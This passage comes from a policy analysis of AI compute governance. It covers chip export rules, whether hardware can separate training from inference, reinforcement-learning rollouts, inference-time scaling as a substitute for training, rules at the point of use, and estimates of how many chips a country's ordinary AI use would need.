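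The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) explicitly uses memory bandwidth as a criterion. It replaces the presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Both limits are just above the MI325X's specifications, a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second. Exporters must report link speed, but the rule doesn't limit it. A version of the H200 with the same arithmetic performance and twice the memory bandwidth would be a better inference chip, but it would not qualify for case-by-case review.

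The licence conditions do not separate training from inference either. Exporters must show that a chip's total shipments to China, measured in TPP, are no more than half its shipments to American customers. They must also rule out military and weapons uses, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and list certain foreign customers who will rent them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing, nobody may pass the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. But an approved civilian company may train a model of any size. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, which helps Chinese companies that want to train models as much as those that want to serve them.

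### Chips that link only in small groups

Inference can run on small groups of chips and frontier pre-training cannot, so some researchers would limit the size of the group. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield propose chips that can connect at high speed to only a fixed number of other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more specific version, which would limit links outside an approved group, or pod, to 1 GB per second. It traces this version to a request for comments in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for technical solutions that might let it exempt chips it would otherwise control. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments* recommended that the government begin with a pilot programme.

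This design fits ordinary inference better than any of the export parameters do. A pod of 64 H100s could hold several copies of DeepSeek-V3, and a country could buy as many pods as it liked. Mid-scale training would be slow. At half their rated speed, 64 H100s would take nearly nine months to train the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier comparison of treaty limits, and more than six years to train the 70-billion-parameter one. A larger pod would shorten these runs, but it would also give a frontier developer larger units to combine.

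Better training methods may also weaken the restriction. Developers can now have distant groups of chips work separately for long periods and combine their results only occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, combined its results once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a two-minute transfer at 1 GB per second would add little delay, and chips in a pod could shorten it by dividing the data among themselves. Nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. The review also found no quantitative analysis of what link speed would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing.

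The same review rates each mechanism on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems exist. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. "Requires R&D" means the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it. The last column below adds a judgement on whether the mechanism could distinguish training from ordinary use.

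| Mechanism | Readiness in 2026 | Could it separate training from use? |
|---|---|---|
| Link limits built into chips | Speculative | Partly, through the size of the group |
| Limits on cluster size through outside equipment | Near-term | Partly, through the size of the cluster |
| Software that classifies cloud workloads | Currently deployable if users cooperate, near-term if they try to evade it | Yes, while the two leave different traces |
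| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Not by itself, since both use operations |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D | No |

By one estimate cited in the review, chips that count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. The methods that already work require a cooperative cloud company or access to the building that houses the chips, so they do not help a supplier that wants to sell chips outright to a government it distrusts.

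### Chips made only for inference

Another approach is to sell a chip whose design makes it poor at training. Engineers have commercial reasons to build one, because an ordinary GPU leaves most of its arithmetic units idle during decode. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* argues for chips with much less arithmetic relative to their memory. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes two products that already emphasise memory. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer and spreads fast memory across it, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the model from elsewhere. SambaNova combines a small amount of very fast memory with larger, slower memory, so one machine can keep many models ready.

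Chips designed around fast memory can still be used for training, and Cerebras has trained a family of language models on its own wafers. To prevent training, an export version would need deliberately weak arithmetic, as the H20 had, but this would make it slow at prefill, the stage that reads the prompt. SPAD proposes two chips, one for prefill and one for decode, the stage that generates the response. This makes commercial sense, but the prefill chip needs strong arithmetic and so looks much like a training chip. If a supplier sold only the decode chip, the buyer would have to find prefill capacity elsewhere.

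### Training that consists largely of inference

Even a chip that could do only inference would contribute to frontier training, because developers now use reinforcement learning (RL) to teach models to reason. In RL, the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematical proof or a programming task. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. The updated model then makes new attempts. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is inference, and developers do it with the same software they use to serve customers.

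Rollouts take up a larger share of each training step as answers get longer. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured a share of 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on one with long chains of reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72%.

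These are shares of the time spent on RL, which is only one part of making a model. If a developer spent a fifth of its chip time on RL and rollouts took 60% of that, rollouts would take 12% of its total chip time. If RL took half the chip time, the figure would be 30%. Leading companies rarely publish how they divide their chip time, so the share for a frontier model is uncertain.

Counting operations understates the share of hardware time that rollouts take. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if a developer trained on every attempt, rollouts would account for only about a quarter of the operations. They can still take more than half the time because decode leaves the arithmetic units idle. A treaty limit in FLOP would therefore give little weight to the part of RL that uses inference hardware the most.

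Engineers already divide training between the two kinds of chip. *RollArt* (2025) describes a system that updates the model on H800s and generates rollouts on H20s. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) compared the same two chips and found that the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient for rollouts, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient for updates. The H20 was therefore the more cost-efficient chip for a large part of training, even though Nvidia had weakened it to satisfy a rule about training.

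Fixed groups would not stop this work either. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an RL run for a 397-billion-parameter model that operates a computer by looking at the screen. The run used 512 H200s for about five days, half for updates and half for rollouts. The rollout chips worked in groups of eight, each holding a copy of the model, and groups that small would fit inside almost any pod. The developers updated the model about once every seven minutes and allowed the rollout copies to lag by up to four updates. If each of the eight chips received part of the model at 1 GB per second, the group could have a new copy in under two minutes. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) notes that large RL jobs increasingly combine several clusters, and *HetRL* (2025) proposes using older and mid-range GPUs at different sites.

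Monitoring also becomes harder. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggested that a cloud company could recognise inference by its constant traffic with the outside world. The Qwen-CUA run kept up to 2,000 simulated computers active and streamed their screens to the model, which from outside might look like a service with 2,000 customers. The regular arrival of new parameters would be one clue that it was training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on users who disguise their work. The review warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable.

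### What hardware separation could still achieve

Weak arithmetic and slow links can still make pre-training slow and expensive. Two thousand H100s at half speed would need just under eight months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield attributes to GPT-4. The same number of H20s would need more than four years. AReaL-Hex found that large numbers of H20s also lose efficiency when they train together, so they would probably take even longer. A buyer could make up the difference with more chips, so a restriction on chip quality has to come with a limit on quantity.

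Suppliers could also sell ordinary GPUs and check how buyers use them. Baker and colleagues argue that this kind of verification could replace some country-wide bans, which they say affect benign uses as well as military ones. Some of the devices they describe would intercept data passing between chips and could be fitted to existing hardware. A country under such a ban would then get chips suited to inference and mid-scale training in exchange for letting foreigners monitor its largest data centres. The devices need substantial research before they could withstand a government determined to cheat.

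Selling H20-like chips in limited numbers is a reasonable compromise for a supplier worried only about new models trained from scratch. The buyer can still run existing models, although handling long prompts and busy services costs more. This compromise offers much less protection against a developer who downloads a capable model and improves it through reinforcement learning. About 310 H20s have the same total memory bandwidth as the 256 H200s that generated the rollouts for Qwen-CUA.

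## Inference-time computing as a substitute for training

Export rules can slow a buyer's pre-training while leaving the buyer free to run finished models. This protects the supplier only if a finished model cannot become much more capable after training. But since late 2024, AI companies have made much of their progress by letting models compute for longer on each task. If this inference-time computing can replace some training compute, part of the danger lies outside frontier training, and the second premise is at best partly true.

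### Ways to spend more on a task

A user can spend extra computing on a task in three ways, and often combines them:

- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and revises them before it answers.
- **More attempts.** The model tries the same problem several times from scratch, and a person or a program picks the best answer, or the most common one.
- **Agents.** The model works on a task for hours, running commands, reading the results and trying again. When the record becomes too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

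*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, in which each step builds on the last, from parallel scaling, in which the attempts are independent. Separate chips can make parallel attempts at the same time, but a single chain of reasoning must be written in order, so a longer chain takes longer. Both kinds of scaling have diminishing returns. Accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of computing, so if ten times as much computing adds five percentage points, the next five points require another tenfold increase.

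### The exchange rate

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the trade-off. He draws on work by Andy Jones on board games and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI. Their results suggest that ten times as much inference often improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord takes a value inside that range, which amounts to

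T′ = T × k^0.7

where T is the compute used to train a model, k is the factor by which its user increases inference on a task, and T′ is the training compute of an equally capable model that uses the normal amount of inference.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement and the strictest of those proposed, and a user runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference compute. By the formula, on the tasks that receive the extra compute, it would perform like a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. That is close to the most permissive proposed limit. To match the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier comparison of treaty limits, it would need only about 70 times the normal inference compute.

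These figures are rough. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the same 10,000-fold increase gives 10²⁶ FLOP, and with an exponent of 1 it gives 10²⁸. The estimates behind the formula date from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models existed, and they describe moderate changes to the practice of the time. Gains often stop after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, so a 10,000-fold increase is near the limit of the range where the formula applies. Extra inference can also replace training only if the task benefits from longer reasoning, as a proof does but recalling a forgotten date doesn't, and if the model can use long reasoning, which it usually learns from RL after pre-training.

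### Ord's argument and its revision

Ord argued in a February 2025 paper that inference scaling threatens to "break" regulation by training compute. A threshold is supposed to single out the few models that could be dangerous, and it fails to do so if users can make a model more capable after regulators have placed it on the safe side. He expected the trouble to begin when someone scaled up inference by a very large factor, such as 100,000, for a few important tasks. The existing approach, Ord wrote, "aims to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects." Regulators could try to count inference as well, but whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on what each customer did with it.

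The main reason for doubt, according to the same paper, is that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which further computing adds nothing. Raising the plateau takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computing. But companies were raising the plateau quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

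All of this concerns inference at deployment, when customers use the finished model. Companies also use inference during training, and not only for RL rollouts. They can let a model reason at length, then train a new model on the results to produce answers of the same quality without the long reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by repeating this cycle. A neural network guided a search through possible moves, the search played better than the network alone, and the developers trained the network to imitate the search. After training, the program was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Nobody has shown that the cycle works as well for language models.

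Inference during training weakens a training limit much less than inference after deployment does, because its operations count towards the total for the run. Ord's concern is that a company could secretly keep a far stronger model for internal use, since the EU's duties apply only once a company puts its model on the market. A treaty that bans the training run itself would not have this gap, provided inspectors recognise reinforcement learning on inference hardware as training.

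Ord's revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), keeps the example of the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP but draws the milder conclusion that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, and he sees no need to abandon them. He expects the most capable systems to remain those with large training runs, because models trained with a lot of computing also benefit from extra inference. He also gives the plateaus more weight and assumes that pre-training might stall near the level of GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 as in the February version.

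The revision also adds two points against a training-only control. Someone who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as gathering the information needed for a biological weapon, would have more models to choose from. And since inference can run at many scattered sites, Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective. The revised position is stronger because the February paper shows how a model could get past a training threshold but gives little reason to think the threshold would stop mattering.

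### What larger budgets buy

The best evidence on how much extra inference helps comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at AISI's full limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to determine exact success rates.

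A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, measures the gain by the length of task, in hours for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's short cyber tasks, this length grew from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

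Cyber tasks may be unusually well suited to extra inference compute, because an agent can see at once whether an exploit has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using up to 12 models and five attempts per task. The table compares the largest compute budget evaluators typically allow with the much larger one in the experiment. The gains are averages over six models.

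| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points |
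| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software are small mostly because evaluators already use large token budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. A health ministry's chatbot would probably gain little from reasoning for hours about a patient's question, though McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that their testing method may have hidden some improvement.

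McFadyen and colleagues also scored generously. They counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed it, and in half the runs the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Independent attempts helped most on the same exam and on HealthBench. When they divided one large budget among ten attempts, the success rate on the exam rose from 42% to 61%, again counting any correct answer. A user who can't tell which of the ten answers is right would have a lower success rate.

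Inference also seems to account for much of what companies gained by training models to reason. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. He estimated how well the reasoning model would do if it wrote only as many tokens as the earlier one, then attributed any improvement at that length to better training and the rest to longer reasoning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and reasoning for up to 30 times as long added 28. Inference thus supplied 82% of the gain on this test, 63% on a set of science questions and 92% on a mathematics competition.

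These shares come from one pair of models. Using the same data, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had estimated the share from inference at about half, partly because they did not adjust for the longer answers that the reasoning model gives even with its reasoning switched off. Ord's percentages also do not mean that an older model could have made the same gains without further training, because the RL taught Claude how to use the longer reasoning.

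Results from ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes reasoning tests with the cost of each score, are less straightforward. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model scored 35% with its reasoning switched off and 63% at the highest setting. The whole test cost about $26,000 at the highest setting, compared with $50,000 with reasoning off, probably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. With software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, for $17,000 to $23,000.

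OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored about three times as high, and wrote fewer tokens, when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. Some ways of getting better results from a trained model therefore use less computing, and a limit on inference would not prevent them.

### Whether weaker models gain as much

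Nearly all of these results come from models that were at or near the frontier when released. AISI tested OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and the newer ones gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its abilities. AISI found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, though a later version levelled off at a high score within that budget.

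ARC Prize's results fit the same pattern. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two then-recent models. The models often understood what a single action did but failed to work out the rules of the game, and more time spent on a mistaken theory might not have helped. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that a model's score typically flattens as its thinking time increases.

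The evidence is strong that freezing training would not freeze what AI can do. If governments banned larger training runs but left existing models in use, as MIRI's draft would, users could still get more out of those models by using more compute on each task. There is only weak evidence that extra inference compute could let a model trained far below the frontier catch up with the leaders. A strict training limit might even reduce the value of extra inference compute, if smaller models stop benefiting from it sooner.

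How far a limit on the size of training runs would also slow progress from inference-time computing depends on why newer models gain more from it. If they gain more because their training runs were larger, the limit restrains progress from both training and inference. If they gain more because of better post-training, a developer might be able to add the same ability to a modest model at low cost. McFadyen and colleagues grouped models by release date, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

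DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-V3, is the best-known example of a model below a threshold. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, a third of the EU's threshold. That amount of training would still have exceeded MIRI's limit. OpenAI has never published o1's training compute, and DeepSeek also used efficient training methods, so nobody can say how much inference contributed to the match.

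*ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a competition on an earlier ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24% on puzzles kept secret for the contest. It describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73 per puzzle and xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16% at $2 to $4, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Few competition teams can train a frontier model, so these results suggest that effort at the point of use can make up for a good deal of training on short puzzles that come with worked examples. It is unknown whether such effort can do the same on a long cyberattack or a research project.

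### Leaving inference free or limiting it

If a government limits only frontier training, users will make permitted models more capable by using more computing for inference, and the limit does not control by how much. Limiting inference as well would extend the rule to the computing that ordinary services depend on.

A cap on computing per task would fall hardest on the most valuable ordinary work. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. It found this pattern in both software engineering and hacking. A cap of 20 million tokens, low enough to have stopped every model from completing The Last Ones, would probably also stop a company's agent from finishing a few days of legitimate programming. It would barely affect the health ministry's chatbot, which gives short answers.

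A cap on total inference could restrict ordinary uses of AI without stopping dangerous ones. Fifty million tokens are enough for one long attempt at a cyber task or for 50,000 chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each. A moderately popular chatbot could therefore reach the cap while a single dangerous project stayed well below it.

Ord suggests a compromise with two thresholds, one at 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and a lower one, perhaps at 10²⁴, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. He concedes that this complicates the rule. The lower threshold would also broaden the rule, because most developers now want their models to reason. A reasoning version of the 70-billion-parameter model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be covered even though it is far from the frontier.

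Defenders of a training-only control can reply that extra inference costs money on every task. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues make the same contrast between training, which a company mostly pays for once, and inference, which it pays for as long as the model is in use. An appendix to Ord's February paper works out what this means for a developer. Leaving out constant factors and post-training, the total computing over a model's life is

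C ≈ ND + dNI

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, d is the number of answers the model gives and I is the number of tokens per answer. Developers usually divide a tenfold increase in training about equally between N and D, so the model becomes about three times as large and each answer costs three times as much. Ten times as much inference makes each answer cost ten times as much. A company with a busy service therefore does better to improve its model through training if it can, and a country unable to do so would pay more for the same quality.

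The expense matters less to someone with a single important task. If a 70-billion-parameter model normally writes 1,000 tokens, a 10,000-fold increase brings that to 10 million. At the theoretical speeds given earlier for an H100, one chip could write them in about 24 minutes if the work can be split into many parallel attempts, or in about two and a half days as one sequential chain. The expense protects against widespread use of inference-boosted models, but it is no obstacle to a few serious misuses, as AISI's $10 attempts also suggest.

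Another reply is that large-scale misuse still needs many chips. This is true, and it is an important limit on what a state could do with models it did not train. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same data centre can run only a hundredth as many copies. A government would need a great deal of hardware to watch its whole population, attack thousands of networks at once or replace a large research staff. But Sastry and colleagues' example of a single person designing a pathogen does not depend on scale. Suppliers would also have to limit the quantity of chips to prevent large-scale misuse, and that capacity cap would affect ordinary services too.

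### Rules at the point of use

Governments could instead let people use as much inference as they like and regulate the risky uses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms for this: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each on the four-step readiness scale used above for hardware controls. Fifteen already have a commercial basis at large providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, although companies built most of them for billing, security or customer service. The table groups the main mechanisms by what a rule could cover, and its last column adds a judgement on the burden for ordinary users.

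| What a rule could cover | Means | Readiness | Burden on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Verified accounts and request logs | Currently deployable | Less privacy |
| How much inference a customer uses | Token counts, including reasoning, and rate limits | Currently deployable | Delays for long agent tasks |
| Where the model runs | Regional records and restrictions | Currently deployable | Heavy if a rule excludes a whole country |
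| What the model produces | Filters on outputs | Currently deployable | Some refusals of legitimate requests |
| What an agent may do | Permissions, isolated workspaces and an off-switch | Currently deployable | Light for most tasks |
| Which model produced an answer | Proof from protected hardware | Near-term | Light |

Such rules can be much narrower than a limit on computing. A provider could let a software company's agent work for a week and still block it from attacking a network it has no permission to enter. The ministry could run its chatbot without a cap, although keeping records of patients' questions would raise privacy problems. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs does.

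Regulators can also ask developers to test models under realistic conditions. In the October report, Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute. Caparelli Piochi would have providers declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can select, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning for high-risk applications. These duties would cost developers money but would not burden most users. They could also cover a model that is below the training threshold but dangerous with a large reasoning budget, since the EU's AI Act, unlike California's recent AI safety law, lets officials designate a model for its capabilities.

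Ansari's ratings show whether the technology is in production, and he is more pessimistic in his separate analysis of how well it would resist an adversary. The mechanisms work against users of low or medium ability when the company running the model cooperates. They are much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines, and he rates none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A supplier that fears a particular government can therefore enforce rules on use only by keeping the model on computers the supplier controls. This gives the supplier a reason to offer that country hosted access but refuse to sell it chips.

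## How much computing ordinary use takes

A supplier that distrusts a government may limit how many chips it sells there, whatever rules apply to individual users. The third premise of the case for narrow denial is that ordinary use would fit within the computing that is left. Whether it would fit depends heavily on how people use AI. If a country's workers each asked a chatbot twenty questions a day, serving them could take about half as many chips as a frontier training run. If the same workers handed long tasks to agents, it could take more than twenty-five times as many chips as the run.

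### A country of 20 million workers

At about two operations per active parameter for each token, the number of chips a service needs is roughly

chips = (W × t × 2N) / (P × u × 86,400)

where W is the number of workers, t is the number of tokens each uses per day, N is the number of active parameters, P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilisation (the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice) and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose that:

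- **Workers:** 20 million people use AI every day.
- **Model:** it has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3.
- **Chips:** they are H100s, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.
- **Utilisation:** it is 10%, since serving leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle.
- **Timing:** requests arrive evenly through the day and night.

Each token then takes 74 billion operations, and one H100 handles about 1,340 tokens a second, or 115 million a day. The table compares two levels of use with a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

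| Work | Amount | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light use, 100,000 tokens per worker a day | 2 trillion tokens a day | 17,000 |
| Heavy use, 5 million tokens per worker a day | 100 trillion tokens a day | 870,000 |
| Frontier training run | 10²⁶ operations in total | 32,500 |

A worker who asks twenty questions a day, each with a few pages of attached text, uses about 100,000 tokens. A worker whose agents run for hours could plausibly use five million a day, since AISI found that a task that takes a skilled person an hour needs millions. Ordinary use takes more computing than the training run above about 190,000 tokens per worker a day, which is less than twice the light user's total.

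Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, so the run in the table is not an extreme case.

Heavy use would also be affordable in a rich country. At $2 an hour for an H100, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry price, light use costs about $15 per worker a year and heavy use about $760. Many employers would pay $760 a year for an agent that saved a skilled employee an hour a day.

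### How the result moves with the assumptions

Utilisation is the least certain number in the example. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a similar figure for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Its main text assumes 5–20%, and its appendix gives a range of 1–10%. The result also depends on the type of arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the speed assumed above (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

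| Change to the example | Chips for light use | Chips for heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,000 | 870,000 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 8,700 | 430,000 |
| Utilisation of 5% | 35,000 | 1.7 million |
| Utilisation of 1% | 170,000 | 8.7 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 10% utilisation | 8,700 | 430,000 |
| All requests within eight hours | 52,000 | 2.6 million |
| Nine-tenths of tokens already processed | 1,700 | 87,000 |
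| Model with 8 billion parameters | 3,700 | 190,000 |

The eight-hour case matters mostly for light use, because people ask questions during the working day while agents can run overnight. The case with reused tokens matters mostly for agents, which send their growing record back to the model at every step. A provider may count all of those tokens again even though its servers have kept the earlier results in the key-value cache, so five million billed tokens can take much less computation than five million new ones.

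Long records also require computing that the formula leaves out. For each new token, a standard model performs a calculation called attention over all the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues approximate the extra operations per token as 2 × layers × attention width × length of the text. In a model with 60 layers and an attention width of 16,000, attention takes as much computing as 37 billion parameters once the text reaches about 39,000 tokens. An agent's record can easily grow longer than that, although some newer models use forms of attention that need less computing.

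Heavy use no longer exceeds the frontier run if several favourable assumptions hold at once. At 20% utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic and nine-tenths of the tokens already processed, 20 million heavy users would need only about 22,000 H100s. Under less favourable assumptions, they would need several million. The example shows that heavy use can outgrow a frontier run, but not how many chips a particular country would need.

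OpenAI's computing use provides a rough check on the light-use figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). It reports that OpenAI split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and inference, and served around a billion people. The inference half works out to about one H100 for every 1,150 users, so 20 million such users would need about 17,400.

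The close match with the example is partly luck, because OpenAI runs several models of different sizes and many of its users open the app only occasionally. Still, the match suggests that 17,000 chips is a reasonable figure for a population that uses AI the way people did in 2025. The heavy-use figure, 870,000 chips, is about as much computing as OpenAI used to serve all its customers worldwide.

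### What a cap on total chips would mean

A capacity cap, of the kind US officials have drawn up for some countries, limits how many tokens a country can process each day. If the country in the example could own only the 32,500 chips needed for the 90-day run, it could supply heavy use to about 750,000 workers, fewer than 4% of the total. The others would get nothing unless those workers used less. The cap would restrict ordinary work even if nobody in the country planned to train a frontier model.

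Light use fits under the same cap, but the cap does not rule out frontier training. The 17,000 chips that serve light users could complete the run in under six months if they had fast enough links and the government switched off the service. To stretch the run to a full year, suppliers would have to limit the country to about 8,000 chips, less than half of what light use requires. A country with 2 million workers would need only 1,700 chips for light use, and those would take more than four years to finish the run.

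A higher training threshold leaves more room for ordinary use. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of that size needs about 325,000 H100s for 90 days. A country could have ten times the chips required for light use and still have far too few for such a run. Heavy use, on the original assumptions, would need more than twice as many chips as the banned run.

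These comparisons cover a single training run, but a developer also needs chips for experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. A developer that trained one 10²⁶-FLOP model a year would need about 83,000 H100s running all year for its research at OpenAI's ratio, or about 35,000 at MiniMax's.

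A supplier might therefore allow a developer more chips than one run requires and still hold it back, if the developer had to discover everything itself. The supplier could not rely on this, because a follower can learn what works from the leaders' publications and models. MiniMax's higher ratio is consistent with such learning, but Z.ai's ratio is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

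### How AI companies divide their computing

Company accounts show how much computing goes to customers. The OpenAI figures for 2024 and the Anthropic figures for 2025 are based on press reports. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its IPO filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI compiled the MiniMax and Z.ai figures and Anthropic's for 2025.

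| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | At most 27% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
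| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

In another estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share for inference at 40% rather than half. Anthropic's figure for 2026 covers paying customers, and free access to its Claude models cost up to another $640 million.

Serving took half or less of the computing at each of these companies. But the rest includes a good deal of inference as well as training, so these shares don't establish that ordinary use is small compared with training. Anthropic's research figure includes its staff's use of Claude. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Reinforcement learning also adds inference to the research figures.

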